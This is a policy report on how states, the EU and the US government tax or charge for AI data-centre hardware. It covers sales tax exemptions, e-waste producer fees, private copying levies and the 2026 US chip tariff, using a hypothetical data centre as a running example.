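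The seller adds sales tax to an invoice that both parties keep. For use tax, the buyer's staff must notice that no tax was charged, know that the purchase was taxable and declare it to a state that has received no notice of the sale. Many businesses overlook use tax, so Kahn Litwin lists supplies, software and fixed assets among the purchases to check. About 80% of the Minnesota filers' use tax gap came from remote purchases, including businesses' direct purchases from manufacturers and wholesalers.

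All of these measurements cover years before the Wayfair ruling. Many remote sellers that charged no tax then must now collect it, so part of the old use tax gap has probably closed. Collection from foreign sellers remains weak, which matters because the hardware is made largely in Asia. From February to May 2026, Washington State offered lower penalties and a shorter look-back period to foreign sellers that had never registered, according to Weaver's *Washington State Offers Temporary Voluntary Disclosure Relief for Non-US Companies*. *An examination of the sales and use tax gap* (Imes, 2013) found in Minnesota's audit data that firms with out-of-state addresses were less likely to be audited and more likely to be non-compliant.

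Large companies also fail to report use tax. In Washington's 2018 study, firms with more than $50 million in yearly income accounted for half of the unreported use tax, before any offset for overpayments. If the operator of the invented data centre owed use tax and left 14.9% of it unpaid, the state would lose $27 million. But the 14.9% is an average across thousands of mostly smaller purchases, and a company is much less likely to overlook the tax on $3 billion of servers than on a small purchase. Exempting the servers would cost the state the full $180 million, even if every company complied with the law.

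### What a data centre must do to qualify

Thirty-seven states offer some form of data centre exemption, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption* (2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group critical of the subsidies, counts 40 in *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), but that count includes property tax breaks, income tax credits and special utility rates.

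Texas exempts data centres certified by the state comptroller from its 6.25% state tax on servers, cooling, generators, software and electricity for up to 15 years. To qualify, a data centre needs at least 100,000 square feet, $200 million of investment over five years and 20 jobs that pay more than the local average. With $500 million and 40 jobs, the exemption lasts 20 years. The hypothetical data centre would invest six times that $500 million minimum. It would save $187.5 million in tax on its first servers, or $4.7 million for each of the 40 jobs it had to create.

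Virginia's sales and use tax exemption for data centres requires an agreement with the state's economic development agency that sets minimum investment and job numbers. The exemption is open to operators and their tenants, so customers in a co-location building can also benefit. It covers routers, chillers, backup generators and replacement equipment, but not the building or software sold separately, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026).

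States check these conditions less closely than the sums involved justify. By July 2026, Texas had certified 138 data centres and audited 20, six of which did not meet the requirements. This 30% failure rate may not apply to the other 118, since the auditors may have chosen doubtful cases first. Virginia requires yearly reports from operators, but neither the tax department nor the development agency independently checked the figures for 2024 and 2025. Some companies claimed more relief than their reported equipment purchases would suggest. The tax department suggested that they may have recorded chillers as construction costs.

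### The cost of the exemptions

Legislators expected these exemptions to cost very little.

| State | Early estimate | Recent official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1.54 million a year | $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Texas | $14.6 million for 2014–15 | $3.3 billion projected for 2028–29 |
| Ohio | $136 million | $1.6 billion |

Virginia's early estimate comes from a state senator cited in Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it*. The higher Ohio figure comes from the state's governor, cited in TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* (2026). The figures cover different periods, so the table is better for showing growth within each state than for ranking the states. At least 14 states do not disclose what their subsidies cost, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

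In fiscal 2025 Virginia exempted $33.2 billion of equipment and software from sales and use tax, as much as eleven data centres like the one in the worked example would buy. The tax relief averaged 5.9% of the price, close to the 6% in that example, and came to about $207,000 for each of the 9,395 direct jobs the operators reported.

Virginia would not have collected $1.94 billion without the exemption, because some data centres would have gone elsewhere. The state's development agency compared the $3.2 billion of relief in fiscal 2024 and 2025 with the $5.3 billion in other state and local taxes that it expected from the same investments and jobs over five years. It assumed that 90% of the investment would not have come without the exemption, a 2019 estimate by the legislature's audit commission. On that assumption, not having the exemption would have cost Virginia and its localities $1.25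 billion.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 90% figure. Any data centre that came without the exemption would have paid the sales tax as well as the other taxes. On the agency's figures, Virginia would have broken even without the exemption if about a quarter of the investment had still come. The Data Center Coalition, which represents large technology companies, told AP (2026) that the tax would "effectively halt investment". State senator Scott Surovell argued that the AI boom and Virginia's appeal to business would keep the industry growing.

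There is also a principled case for exempting servers, whatever the effect on where data centres are built. Korinek and Lockwood's objection to taxing business use of computing applies to a sales tax on servers too. The Minnesota Society of CPAs' *Minnesota Tax on Professional Services* (2019) adds that the state would tax the same input twice, once when a business buys it and again in the price of what the business sells. By this standard, servers and most other business purchases should be exempt, but states widely tax those other purchases, as *The impact of imposing sales taxes on business inputs*, a study for the Council On State Taxation, shows. An exemption with a $200 million threshold favours large data centres over small ones and over other industries that pay tax on their machines.

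### Repeals and limits in 2026

In February 2026, Bloomberg Tax's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* (2026) counted at least 27 bills in 14 states to end or tighten incentives. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities later counted at least 25 states where lawmakers had introduced bills during the year, and eight that had passed them. Only Maine repealed all its data centre subsidies. *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them* (Corbley, 2026) reported that Pennsylvania's legislature passed a repeal in late June, but the Center does not count it as a full repeal.

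Several other states suspended their exemptions. Arizona's budget froze its exemption through 2029 (Priest, 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). Ohio's governor paused new applications in May (The Daily Signal, *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech*). Illinois's governor announced a two-year suspension in February, although TechRadar later described the pause as indefinite.

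Washington State stops issuing sales tax exemption certificates for refurbished data centres in July 2026, according to VATupdate's *Washington Ends Sales Tax Exemption for Refurbished Data Centers Starting July 2026* (2026), but new ones can still qualify. The law firm Venable explains in *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026) that lawmakers may see replacement equipment as less likely to bring new development. An operator with a building and a grid connection is also less able to leave. If the invented data centre opened under such a rule and replaced its servers after five years at the same price, it would owe no tax on the first servers and $180 million on the replacements, at a 6% rate.

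Virginia's Senate voted to end the state's sales and use tax exemption for data centres from January 2027, but the final budget kept it and added a temporary tax on data centres' electricity. The exemption runs to 2035, and operators that meet higher investment and job thresholds can extend it to 2040 or 2050, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

In Texas, lawmakers filed at least five repeal bills on 9 November 2026 for the session that begins in January. Two of them differ in how they treat existing data centres, as the National Law Review explains. House Bill 167 would let the 138 certified sites keep their exemptions until their terms expire, while Senate Bill 293, as its author describes it, would end them on the day the law takes effect. For the invented data centre, the next $3 billion of servers would be free of state sales tax under the first bill and incur $187.5 million of it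 under the second. Landlords and tenants would split that tax according to their leases, and the comptroller could collect it through the returns that server makers already file.

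## European charges on producers and importers of electronics

California requires shops to remit its recycling fee, but the European Union puts the duty on the firm that first supplies electronic equipment in a country, usually a manufacturer or an importer, and requires that firm to register. Directive 2012/19/EU (EU, 2012) sets these rules for waste electrical and electronic equipment, which includes old servers, phones and toasters. The national registers record firms and the weight of what they sell, but not individual machines.

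Many of the same firms also owe private copying levies, which compensate musicians, film-makers and other rightholders for copies people make at home. Disputes over these levies have produced detailed case law on how to exempt professional buyers and how to collect from sellers abroad. A levy on accelerators would raise both problems.

### Who counts as the producer

The waste directive is based on extended producer responsibility, the principle that firms pay for handling their products once they become waste. According to EPRS's *Extended producer responsibility* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, one early argument for the principle was fair competition, since producers receive an indirect subsidy if the public pays for the waste.

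Under the directive, a firm can be a "producer" without manufacturing anything. A firm established in a member state is a producer there if it makes equipment under its own brand, sells other makers' equipment under its own brand, or places equipment from another country on the national market. A firm established elsewhere is a producer if it sells directly to users in that member state at a distance, for example online. A shop that resells a registered producer's branded goods is a distributor, not a producer. A bank that finances a purchase or lease is not a producer unless it also imports or sells the equipment.

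"Placing on the market" means supplying a product in a member state for the first time, on a professional basis, whether for payment or free of charge. The test applies to each national market separately, so a firm that sells servers in Germany and France may have to register, report and pay in both.

These definitions are a poor fit for a cloud company that imports servers for its own use, because they all depend on one party supplying the equipment to another.

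| How the servers reach the data centre | Likely producer |
|---|---|
| A local distributor imports them and sells them to the operator | The distributor |
| The operator orders them at a distance from a server maker abroad | The server maker |
| A local subsidiary imports them and supplies them to the affiliate that runs the site | The subsidiary |
| One company builds servers abroad and installs them in its own building | Unclear |

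In the last case, a literal reading of the directive leaves no producer, because the company never supplies the servers to anyone. A national authority could treat the import as a supply, or national law could explicitly cover equipment imported for own use. The gap matters little for waste from a few office computers, but the largest cloud companies design many of their own machines, so a levy on accelerators that copied the EU's definition could miss some of the biggest owners.

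Data centre operators might also claim two exclusions in the directive, but both claims look weak. The first exclusion covers large-scale fixed installations, which must be permanent parts of a dedicated site and replaceable only by the same specially designed equipment. Operators regularly replace racks with different models, so ordinary servers would not qualify. The second covers equipment designed solely for research and development and sold only between businesses. An accelerator that trains research models can also run a commercial chatbot, so it probably does not meet this test.

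### Registration, reports and payment

Each member state keeps its own register, where producers enter their details and the quantities they sell. Governments compile yearly figures by weight and category for the European Commission. They must also inspect what producers report and set penalties. The system therefore depends on producers reporting the type and weight of their equipment, and an auditor can compare both with shipping documents.

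A producer in one member state that sells at a distance to users in another must appoint an authorised representative there. The representative takes over the producer's duties under a written mandate, so the national authority can hold a person or firm in its own country responsible for them. A server maker outside the EU that sells directly to European users must register in each country it sells to, either itself or through a representative.

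According to EPRS, the Commission has proposed suspending until 2035 the duty of EU firms to appoint representatives, with no equivalent general exemption for firms outside the EU. Critics in Germany read the electronics proposal differently and warned that it would also remove representatives for non-EU sellers. In October 2026 the European Parliament voted to limit the suspension to small and micro firms in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back waste exemption for small businesses amid circular economy push*. Firms that qualified would still owe the waste fees.

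Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on packaging in December, described in The Brussels Times' *EU suspends packaging producer rules for small players until 2032*. The deal exempts EU producers that place less than one tonne a year on another country's market, and lets authorities withdraw the exemption from a firm that splits its business to stay below that limit. A levy on accelerators that exempts small owners would need a similar safeguard.

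Producers pay for recycling separately from registration. Most join a producer responsibility organisation, a collective scheme that arranges collection and treatment and charges its members. The directive also lets producers meet their duty individually, as many do in Germany. Where a scheme charges by weight, the producer pays a rate per kilogram sold that depends on the type of equipment, and usually recovers the cost in its prices.

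### Household goods and professional servers

The directive distinguishes between waste from private households and waste from other users, and this affects how much money a producer has to set aside in advance.

| Duty | Household equipment | Professional equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Free return points, and free return to a shop when buying a replacement | Producers provide for collection |
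| Payment | Producers pay at least from the collection point onwards | Producers pay, but can agree other terms with the user |
| Guarantee of future payment | Required for each product placed on the market | No general requirement |
| Waste from before the rules applied | Current producers share the cost, for example by market share | The supplier of a replacement pays, or the user does |

A guarantee protects the public if a producer of household electronics disappears before its goods become waste. The producer can provide this guarantee by joining a suitable scheme, buying recycling insurance or putting money in a blocked bank account.

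Equipment that both households and businesses are likely to use counts as household equipment, whoever buys it. A company's laptop therefore falls under the household rules, and a workstation with a graphics card made for video games would too. The household rules don't cover the 833 racks in the invented data centre.

For those racks, the server maker and the operator can set their own terms. The contract might require the server maker to collect the racks after five years, or let the operator sell them to a refurbisher and keep the proceeds. A large operator has the bargaining power and lawyers to negotiate such terms, so the directive can leave more to contract than it does for someone with an old television. These contracts also make the cost harder to see, because part of it is included in the price of the servers or the terms of a resale.

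### What Germany charges

Stiftung ear, a foundation with the powers of a public authority, runs Germany's register. It charges producers, authorised representatives and several other parties under a federal fee regulation, according to its *Costs and fees*. The rates below come from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the German government's *ElektroGBattGGebV*. The last column shows the total for one registration and four quarterly payments, before value added tax.

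| Year | Registration, per brand and type of equipment | Account, per quarter | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €12.40 | €24.10 | €108.80 |
| 2024 | €11.50 | €43.90 | €187.10 |
| 2025 | €9.50 | €32.80 | €140.70 |

In 2025 a producer with five types of equipment under one brand would have paid €178.70 in its first year. Some producers owed more. Checking an individual producer's guarantee, for example, cost another €156.90.

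If the invented data centre were in Germany and one producer supplied all its servers under one brand and equipment type, the producer would pay a basic register charge of €140.70 at 2025 rates. That is about 13 cents per tonne, or less than a quarter of a cent per accelerator. A producer that sold a single server would pay the same, because the fee covers the work of keeping an account, which does not grow with the weight sold. The staff time needed for the reports costs more than the fee.

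In *Novelle des Elektro- und Elektronikgesetzes* (2025), the German machinery industry association VDMA welcomed a plan to make reports on exported equipment yearly instead of monthly. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) puts producers' annual savings at €3.9 million from a common registration format and €7.3 million from a common reporting format.

Recycling costs depend on weight, so they are much larger. Rates for collective schemes differ by country and equipment, and producers of professional equipment might not use a scheme. The table therefore applies two assumed rates to the 1,100 tonnes of servers, along with a charge the Commission has proposed for member states.

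| Charge on 1,100 tonnes | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| German register, first year | Producer | €140.70 |
| Assumed scheme rate of €0.10 per kilogram | Producer | €110,000 |
| Assumed scheme rate of €1 per kilogram | Producer | €1.1 million |
| Proposed EU charge of €2 per kilogram, if none is collected | Member state | €2.2 million |

These sums are tiny compared with the $3 billion purchase. A producer could legally lower the scheme fee by replacing steel frames with aluminium ones, or evade part of it by under-reporting the racks' weight.

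The proposed charge on member states, explained in Mondaq's *EU WEEE Directive Reform*, would raise money for the EU budget. It would be based on the average weight of electronics placed on the market in the three preceding years, minus the weight of e-waste collected. A delivery of 1,100 tonnes of servers to Germany would raise that average by 367 tonnes for three years, so Germany would owe about €733,000 a year, or €2.2 million in total. But servers with a five-year life would still be running throughout those three years, so Germany would pay for not collecting equipment that nobody had thrown away.

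Since 2019 the EU's e-waste directive has required countries to collect either 65% of the average weight of electronics sold in the three preceding years or 85% of the e-waste generated. The Commission found that 24 member states had missed the target, but fast growth in sales makes the first measure hard to meet. *Europe's growing e-waste crisis demands urgent action, NGOs warn* (2026), a statement from the EEB, a federation of environmental groups, uses Eurostat figures to put sales at 14.6 million tonnes in 2024, up 91% since 2012, and collection at 5.5 million tonnes. A rapid build-out of data centres would lower the measured collection rate for years, even if operators later recycled all the equipment.

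Little reliable information exists on what the collective schemes spend. The Commission's evaluation summary gives an average of €2,449 a year per producer organisation for collection, treatment and logistics. That figure can hardly be right. EuRIC (2025), a federation of recyclers, puts the weight collected in 2021 at 4.9 million tonnes. Even a thousand organisations spending €2,449 each would have spent only about 50 cents a tonne. The Commission concedes that data on costs are scarce and that producers' fees do not fully cover what local councils spend on collection.

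Equipment can also leave the country before it becomes waste. If the invented data centre sold its five-year-old racks to a buyer outside the EU, someone there would eventually have to dismantle them, but the contribution paid on them would normally stay in Europe. In *Rewiring Producer Responsibility for E Waste* (2026), the EEB asks the Commission to study a way for contributions to follow exported equipment.

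### Sellers who never register

A free rider is a producer that sells equipment without registering or paying, leaving others to pay for handling its waste. The Commission concluded in 2025 that the directive had failed to ensure that all producers, particularly online sellers, met their obligations. Its summary contains no estimate of how much free riders avoid paying. It reports that 46% of e-waste generated in the EU is not collected separately, but that share also includes illegal exports, waste in scrap metal and waste whose fate is unknown, so it is a poor measure of how many producers registered.

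Official sales figures cannot close this gap because they come largely from the firms that do report. In a note reproduced by EU Reporter (2025), Eurostat warns that reported weights may be too low, partly because countries struggle to count cross-border online sales and non-compliant producers. A free rider's goods are missing from the weight sold but can still be counted in the weight collected, so free riding can make a country's collection rate look better than it is. Under the proposed charge of €2 per kilogram, a government that registered free riders could therefore owe the EU more.

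Estimates of lost producer fees are rough. In the Council of the EU's *On-line marketplaces* (2024), Czechia, Denmark, France and Slovakia estimated that Czechia loses tens of millions of euros in these fees each year. That sum covers packaging and batteries as well as electronics, and the four governments did not explain how they calculated it. According to ERP's *Batteries and electronics* (2025), the Czech environment minister later told colleagues that one Chinese platform alone had more than half a million registered producers. Customs officers cannot check each small parcel from such sellers for a registration number.

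Better evidence is starting to emerge from the United Kingdom, which kept similar rules after leaving the EU. Foreign firms selling through online marketplaces often did not register, according to a UK government explanatory memorandum (2025). The government therefore made the marketplaces responsible. Under the plan in its *Summary of responses and government response*, each marketplace joins a compliance scheme, pays a registration fee and reports the weight of electronics its overseas sellers place on the UK market.

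Marketplaces had to begin recording sales on 12 August 2025. A1 Lighting Magazine (2026) reported that, in the first figures, they accounted for 13.8% of consumer lamps and 11.8% of light fittings by weight. An industry representative expected these shares to exceed 35% and 25% once the figures covered a full year and included the missing marketplaces. The representative was extrapolating from less than five months of data, and the industry competes with the marketplace sellers. The estimate also covers all overseas sales through marketplaces, including those by firms that had registered, so it is an upper limit for earlier free riding through that channel. The same share would be implausible for server racks, because lamps are much cheaper, lighter and easier to post.

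Germany requires marketplaces to check that producers have registered before letting them sell. A registration number doesn't prove that a seller pays what it owes, since the seller can use another firm's number or register a shell company and then report too little weight. In France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and the UK, Amazon reports and pays waste fees for sellers on its own site. But Amazon (2026) argues against becoming the sellers' authorised representative, because a representative is responsible for all of a producer's sales in a country and a marketplace can see only the sales made on its own site.

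Professional servers pass through far fewer hands and have better sales records. The risk of evasion is greater for second-hand accelerators sold one at a time, which are much more like the parcels that already escape the European registers.

### A levy for copies made at home

A 2001 EU directive lets member states allow people to copy music, films and other works for private use, provided that rightholders receive fair compensation. Most countries that allow such copying fund this compensation through levies on blank discs, drives, phones and other devices that can store copies. The levy usually depends on the type of device, and often on its storage capacity.

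The private user causes the harm and should in principle pay for it. Billing every household is impractical, so countries charge the manufacturer or importer instead. That company reports its sales to a collecting society, which collects money for rightholders and distributes it among them, and adds the levy to its price. The levy is based on a rough estimate of how many copies people will make, and a buyer who never copies anything still pays it.

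That reasoning does not hold when a hospital buys a hard drive for patient records. The leading ruling is Padawan, case C-467/08, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2010. Padawan was a Spanish shop that sold blank discs and MP3 players. SGAE, a collecting society, claimed about €16,800 from it for sales between 2002 and 2004, under a tariff that did not distinguish between private and professional buyers.

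The Court held that a levy must be linked to the equipment's presumed use for private copying. Spain could presume that private individuals would use a device to its full capacity, so SGAE did not have to prove that anyone had made copies. But a country may not charge the levy on all equipment indiscriminately, including equipment that professionals buy for purposes clearly unrelated to private copying. The test depends largely on who the buyer is, which an invoice usually shows.

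Spain then abolished its levy and paid rightholders from the state budget. In 2016 the Court rejected that scheme as well, because general taxes also come from companies, which do not benefit from the private copying exception. Spain brought back a levy on devices in 2017.

### Exemption first or refund later

In Padawan, the Court did not decide whether professional buyers had to be exempt from the start or could pay first and claim a refund. In Amazon (C-521/11), an Austrian dispute decided in 2013, it accepted a general levy with refunds if practical difficulties justified it. The right to a refund had to be effective and not excessively difficult to claim.

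Italy's system failed that test in Microsoft Mobile Sales, case C-110/15, decided in 2016. Microsoft's phone business, HP, Samsung and other companies challenged a levy on devices and storage media. An importer could get an exemption for professional sales only by signing an agreement with SIAE, the society that held a legal monopoly on representing authors. Refunds went only to the final user, and private individuals could not claim them.

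The Court found two faults. Anyone seeking an exemption had to negotiate with a body that represented the levy's recipients, and no general rule guaranteed equal treatment. The importer also could not claim a refund, even when it had paid the levy on devices it sold to a business. A government that wants to exempt some owners of accelerators from a levy would avoid this dispute by publishing objective conditions and letting the firm that paid the levy reclaim it.

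In a later Spanish case, Ametic (C-263/21), the Court allowed a body controlled by collecting societies to issue exemption certificates and refunds. The body must decide in good time, on objective criteria that leave it no discretion, and applicants must be able to challenge a refusal.

Exemptions and refunds impose different costs. Suppose a country charges €10 per storage drive. A small firm that buys 20 drives can reclaim €200, but if collecting invoices and filling in the form takes four hours at €50 an hour, the claim also costs €200. A sensible firm would not apply, and rightholders would keep money meant to compensate them for copying that never happened.

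Processing claims also costs the society money. If it spends two hours checking each claim at the same hourly rate, it would spend €1 million to return €2 million on 10,000 claims of €200. With exemption certificates, it could check a few hundred importers' sales records once a year. Certificates would move part of the cost from the buyer to the seller, because importers would have to keep proof of who bought each exempt drive. Some private buyers might also pose as businesses to get the exemption.

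A large buyer can claim the refund cheaply, but waiting for it costs money. Suppose each of the roughly 15,000 server trays in the invented data centre holds eight drives. At €10 each, the levy on the 120,000 drives would be €1.2 million. At an interest rate of 8% a year, a six-month wait for the refund would cost the operator €48,000. An exemption certificate would save the operator that sum, and the importer would never have to send the €1.2 million.

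Accelerators are unlikely to face these levies because they process data and do not store a household's films. The levies could more plausibly apply to storage servers. In Austro-Mechana v Strato (C-433/20), the Court ruled in 2022 that the private copying exception covers copies that people store in the cloud. But a country need not charge the cloud provider if rightholders receive fair compensation in another way, such as levies on the phones and computers that customers use to upload files.

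### Sales from another country

Case C-462/09 concerned Opus, a German company that sold blank media online to Dutch customers through websites in Dutch. Opus wrote its terms so that the customer was the importer and therefore owed the levy, and it paid no levy in either country. The Dutch collecting society could hardly pursue thousands of people for a few euros each.

The Court decided in 2011 that a country which allows private copying must make sure that rightholders actually receive compensation for the harm on its territory, even if the seller is established in another member state. If collecting the levy from buyers was impossible in practice, Dutch courts had to interpret national law, as far as they could, so that the commercial seller owed it.

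The Amazon ruling also held that having paid a similar levy in another member state does not exempt a seller from paying in the country of sale. The seller can claim a refund from the first country, which had no right to the money, but it has to deal with two collecting societies and finance both payments until the refund arrives.

The contract clause that Opus used would achieve much less with a data centre. If a foreign server maker named the operator as importer of 60,000 accelerators, the tax office would have one large, easily found debtor. Exempting professional buyers is simple for a private copying levy but useless for most levies on accelerators, because nearly every buyer is a business. An exemption for medical research, for example, would have to depend on how the hardware is used.

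## The United States' 25% tariff on advanced AI chips

In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. No statute provided for such a payment, and two laws were obstacles to it. In January 2026 the government instead put a 25% tariff on imports of a few accelerator models. It also required chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, so that customs could collect the tariff when they entered. Most uses inside the country are exempt, so the tariff on the same accelerator can be thousands of dollars or nothing, depending on what the importer plans to do with it.

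### A 15% share of Chinese sales

The arrangement covered chips, such as Nvidia's H20, that the two companies had weakened to satisfy earlier export limits. Later that month Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if political problems eased. The government's share would have been $300 million to $750 million.

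The first obstacle is in Article I of the Constitution: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The ban binds Congress as well as the president, so a new statute would not remove it. Calling the 15% a fee would probably not help either. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), exporters challenged a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of their cargo. The Supreme Court held that it was a tax, because the value of a cargo does not reliably reflect the harbour services a ship uses. A 15% share of revenue has the same defect, because the charge would be $150 million on a $1 billion order and $150,000 on a $1 million order, even if officials did the same work on both.

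The government had one good reply, which is that TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a chip that travels from there to China has arguably not left any US state.

The second obstacle applies wherever the chips are shipped from. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, at 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export licence application. The government could argue that the 15% was a condition of selling under the licence, not a fee for considering the application. This distinction is weak when a company cannot get a licence without agreeing to pay. But only the companies would clearly have had the right to sue, and they wanted the licences.

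Nvidia had nothing to pay when Kress spoke because it had sold no H20s to China in the quarter she was reporting. It is unclear whether Nvidia or AMD paid anything later. In November 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* still said only that Nvidia had agreed to give the 15%, and mentioned no payment.

### Bringing China-bound chips through customs

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. In January, a Commerce Department rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use, the buyer must follow compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory must test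 the chips in the United States.

Customs can collect the tariff because the testing condition requires H200s to enter the United States, when they would otherwise travel directly from Taiwan to China. An importer brings them in and pays the duty, the laboratory tests them, and the exporter ships them to China under its licence. The law firm WSGR describes the tariff as a way for the government to obtain a cut of the permitted sales.

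The president imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026, effective the next day, through Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict or tax imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Secretary had found that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down many of the administration's other tariffs, but those rested on an emergency powers law. Before that ruling, the law firm Snell & Wilmer had advised importers not to expect it to end Section 232 tariffs.

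As an import duty, the tariff falls outside the wording of both bans on export charges, though it may still conflict with their purpose. The Constitution forbids taxing goods because they are exported, and a challenger could point out that this tariff exempts most of the goods that stay in the United States. The government could answer that some domestic buyers pay it too. As with the 15% charge, the firms with the strongest legal case need licences from the government they would be suing.

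Customs normally refunds 99% of the duty when an importer re-exports goods unused, which is known as drawback. On a $100,000 shipment, the importer would pay $25,000 and get $24,750 back, so a tariff meant for re-exported chips would raise almost nothing. The proclamation therefore bars drawback.

The other rule concerns foreign trade zones, fenced sites on US soil where firms can store and process goods before any duty is due. A firm in a zone can often build imported parts into a different product and pay that product's rate. For covered chips, the proclamation requires "privileged foreign status", which fixes the classification and the rate when the goods enter the zone, so building an H200 into another machine there does not remove the 25% tariff.

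### Which accelerators are covered

The tariff applies to goods in three customs categories if they are or contain a chip within set performance limits. Subheading 8471.50 covers processing units, including most servers, 8471.80 covers other computer units, and 8473.30 covers parts and accessories such as circuit boards. Importers normally declare bare processors under heading 8542, which the tariff does not cover. A firm that imports packaged chips and mounts them on boards in the United States therefore appears to owe no tariff on them, which fits the aim of encouraging domestic manufacturing.

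The annex defines the chips by two measurements. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, and the factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Multiplying by the bit length largely removes the effect of numerical precision on the result. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half that on 16-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. If the results differ, the highest counts. The second measurement is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

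A covered chip must fall inside one of two bands:

| Band | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| First | More than 14,000 and less than 17,500 | More than 4,500 and less than 5,000 GB/s |
| Second | More than 20,800 and less than 21,100 | More than 5,800 and less than 6,200 GB/s |

Applied to the makers' published specifications, the bands pick out very few products:

| Accelerator | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Covered |
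|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 GB/s | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes, first band |
| AMD MI300X | 20,900 | 5,300 GB/s | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes, second band |
| Nvidia GB200, per accelerator | 40,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

The customs broker GHY also names the H200 and the MI325X as covered products in *U.S. Imposes 25% Tariff on Semiconductors Under Section 232*.

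The tariff doesn't cover the newest accelerators because their performance exceeds the upper limits of these bands. This is probably because the tariff follows export policy. The United States still bans sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, so there are no licensed sales of them to China to charge.

The 25% tariff applies to the value of the whole imported article, not just the chip inside it, so an importer of a complete H200 server also pays duty on its memory, frame and power supplies. Importers can lawfully reduce the duty by importing only the accelerator boards and buying the rest in the United States.

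### End-use exemptions

The proclamation exempts seven uses within the United States, each with its own customs heading.

| Heading | Exempt use | Definition in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.03 | Data centres | More than 100 MW of new load dedicated to AI |
| 9903.79.04 | Repairs or replacements | None |
| 9903.79.05 | Research and development | Systematic study, or applying knowledge to make useful products, services or methods |
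| 9903.79.06 | Startups | "Emerging growth companies" under securities law |
| 9903.79.07 | Consumer electronics outside data centres | Includes gaming, workstations and cars |
| 9903.79.08 | Civil industry outside data centres | Includes factory robots and machinery |
| 9903.79.09 | Public sector | None |

The Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses that strengthen the domestic supply chain.

Some of these definitions are generous. Much of what an AI company does could count as applying knowledge to make a useful service, and an emerging growth company can have revenue of up to $1.235 billion a year, far more than most people would expect of a startup. The 100 MW condition is stricter and disadvantages smaller sites, as the investment thresholds in state sales tax exemptions do. A large bank that put $40 million of H200 servers in a 5 MW computer room to answer customers' questions would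 probably owe $10 million. If it rented space for the same servers in a new 300 MW AI data centre, it could claim the exemption, because the 100 MW minimum applies to the facility, not the tenant.

The word "new" is also a problem, because a data centre that replaces old servers with H200s may add no load. Its operator would then have to rely on the exemption for replacements, and the annex leaves unclear whether that covers an entire hall of servers or only a failed board.

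### What the importer declares and proves

The importer of record, the party legally responsible for the customs declaration, both owes the tariff and remits it. It claims an exemption by entering the heading for that exemption on the declaration. If no exemption applies, it owes the 25% under heading 9903.79.01. Joffroy's *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero*, a customs broker's guide, describes two identical $100,000 shipments from one supplier to one importer. The importer owes $25,000 on one and nothing on the other because the declared uses differ.

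Importers of ordinary computer parts have to make a declaration too, because everything in the three categories needs a statement of whether the tariff applies, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. An importer of desktop motherboards, for example, uses heading 9903.79.02, which covers goods outside the performance bands and adds no duty. The importer has to work out from the maker's data sheet whether the tariff applies, whereas manufacturers in California tell shops which models carry the battery fee. Customs brokers use forms to collect the declaration. Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026) asks the importer to describe the goods and sign that it understands its responsibilities, and warns that failure to pay can lead to action by customs.

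The filing instructions in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* specify the codes and their order on the form, but not what proof of use an importer needs, such as whether a buyer's letter is enough or a power contract is required. Snell & Wilmer advises importers to keep complete and consistent documents, backed by internal controls, because enforcement increasingly focuses on exemption claims.

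General customs law partly fills the gap by requiring importers to take reasonable care over their declarations and keep the records for five years. For some other goods whose duty depends on their actual use, the importer states the intended use on entry and must prove the actual use within three years. The proclamation allows the Commerce Secretary to introduce end-use certificates, which could work similarly.

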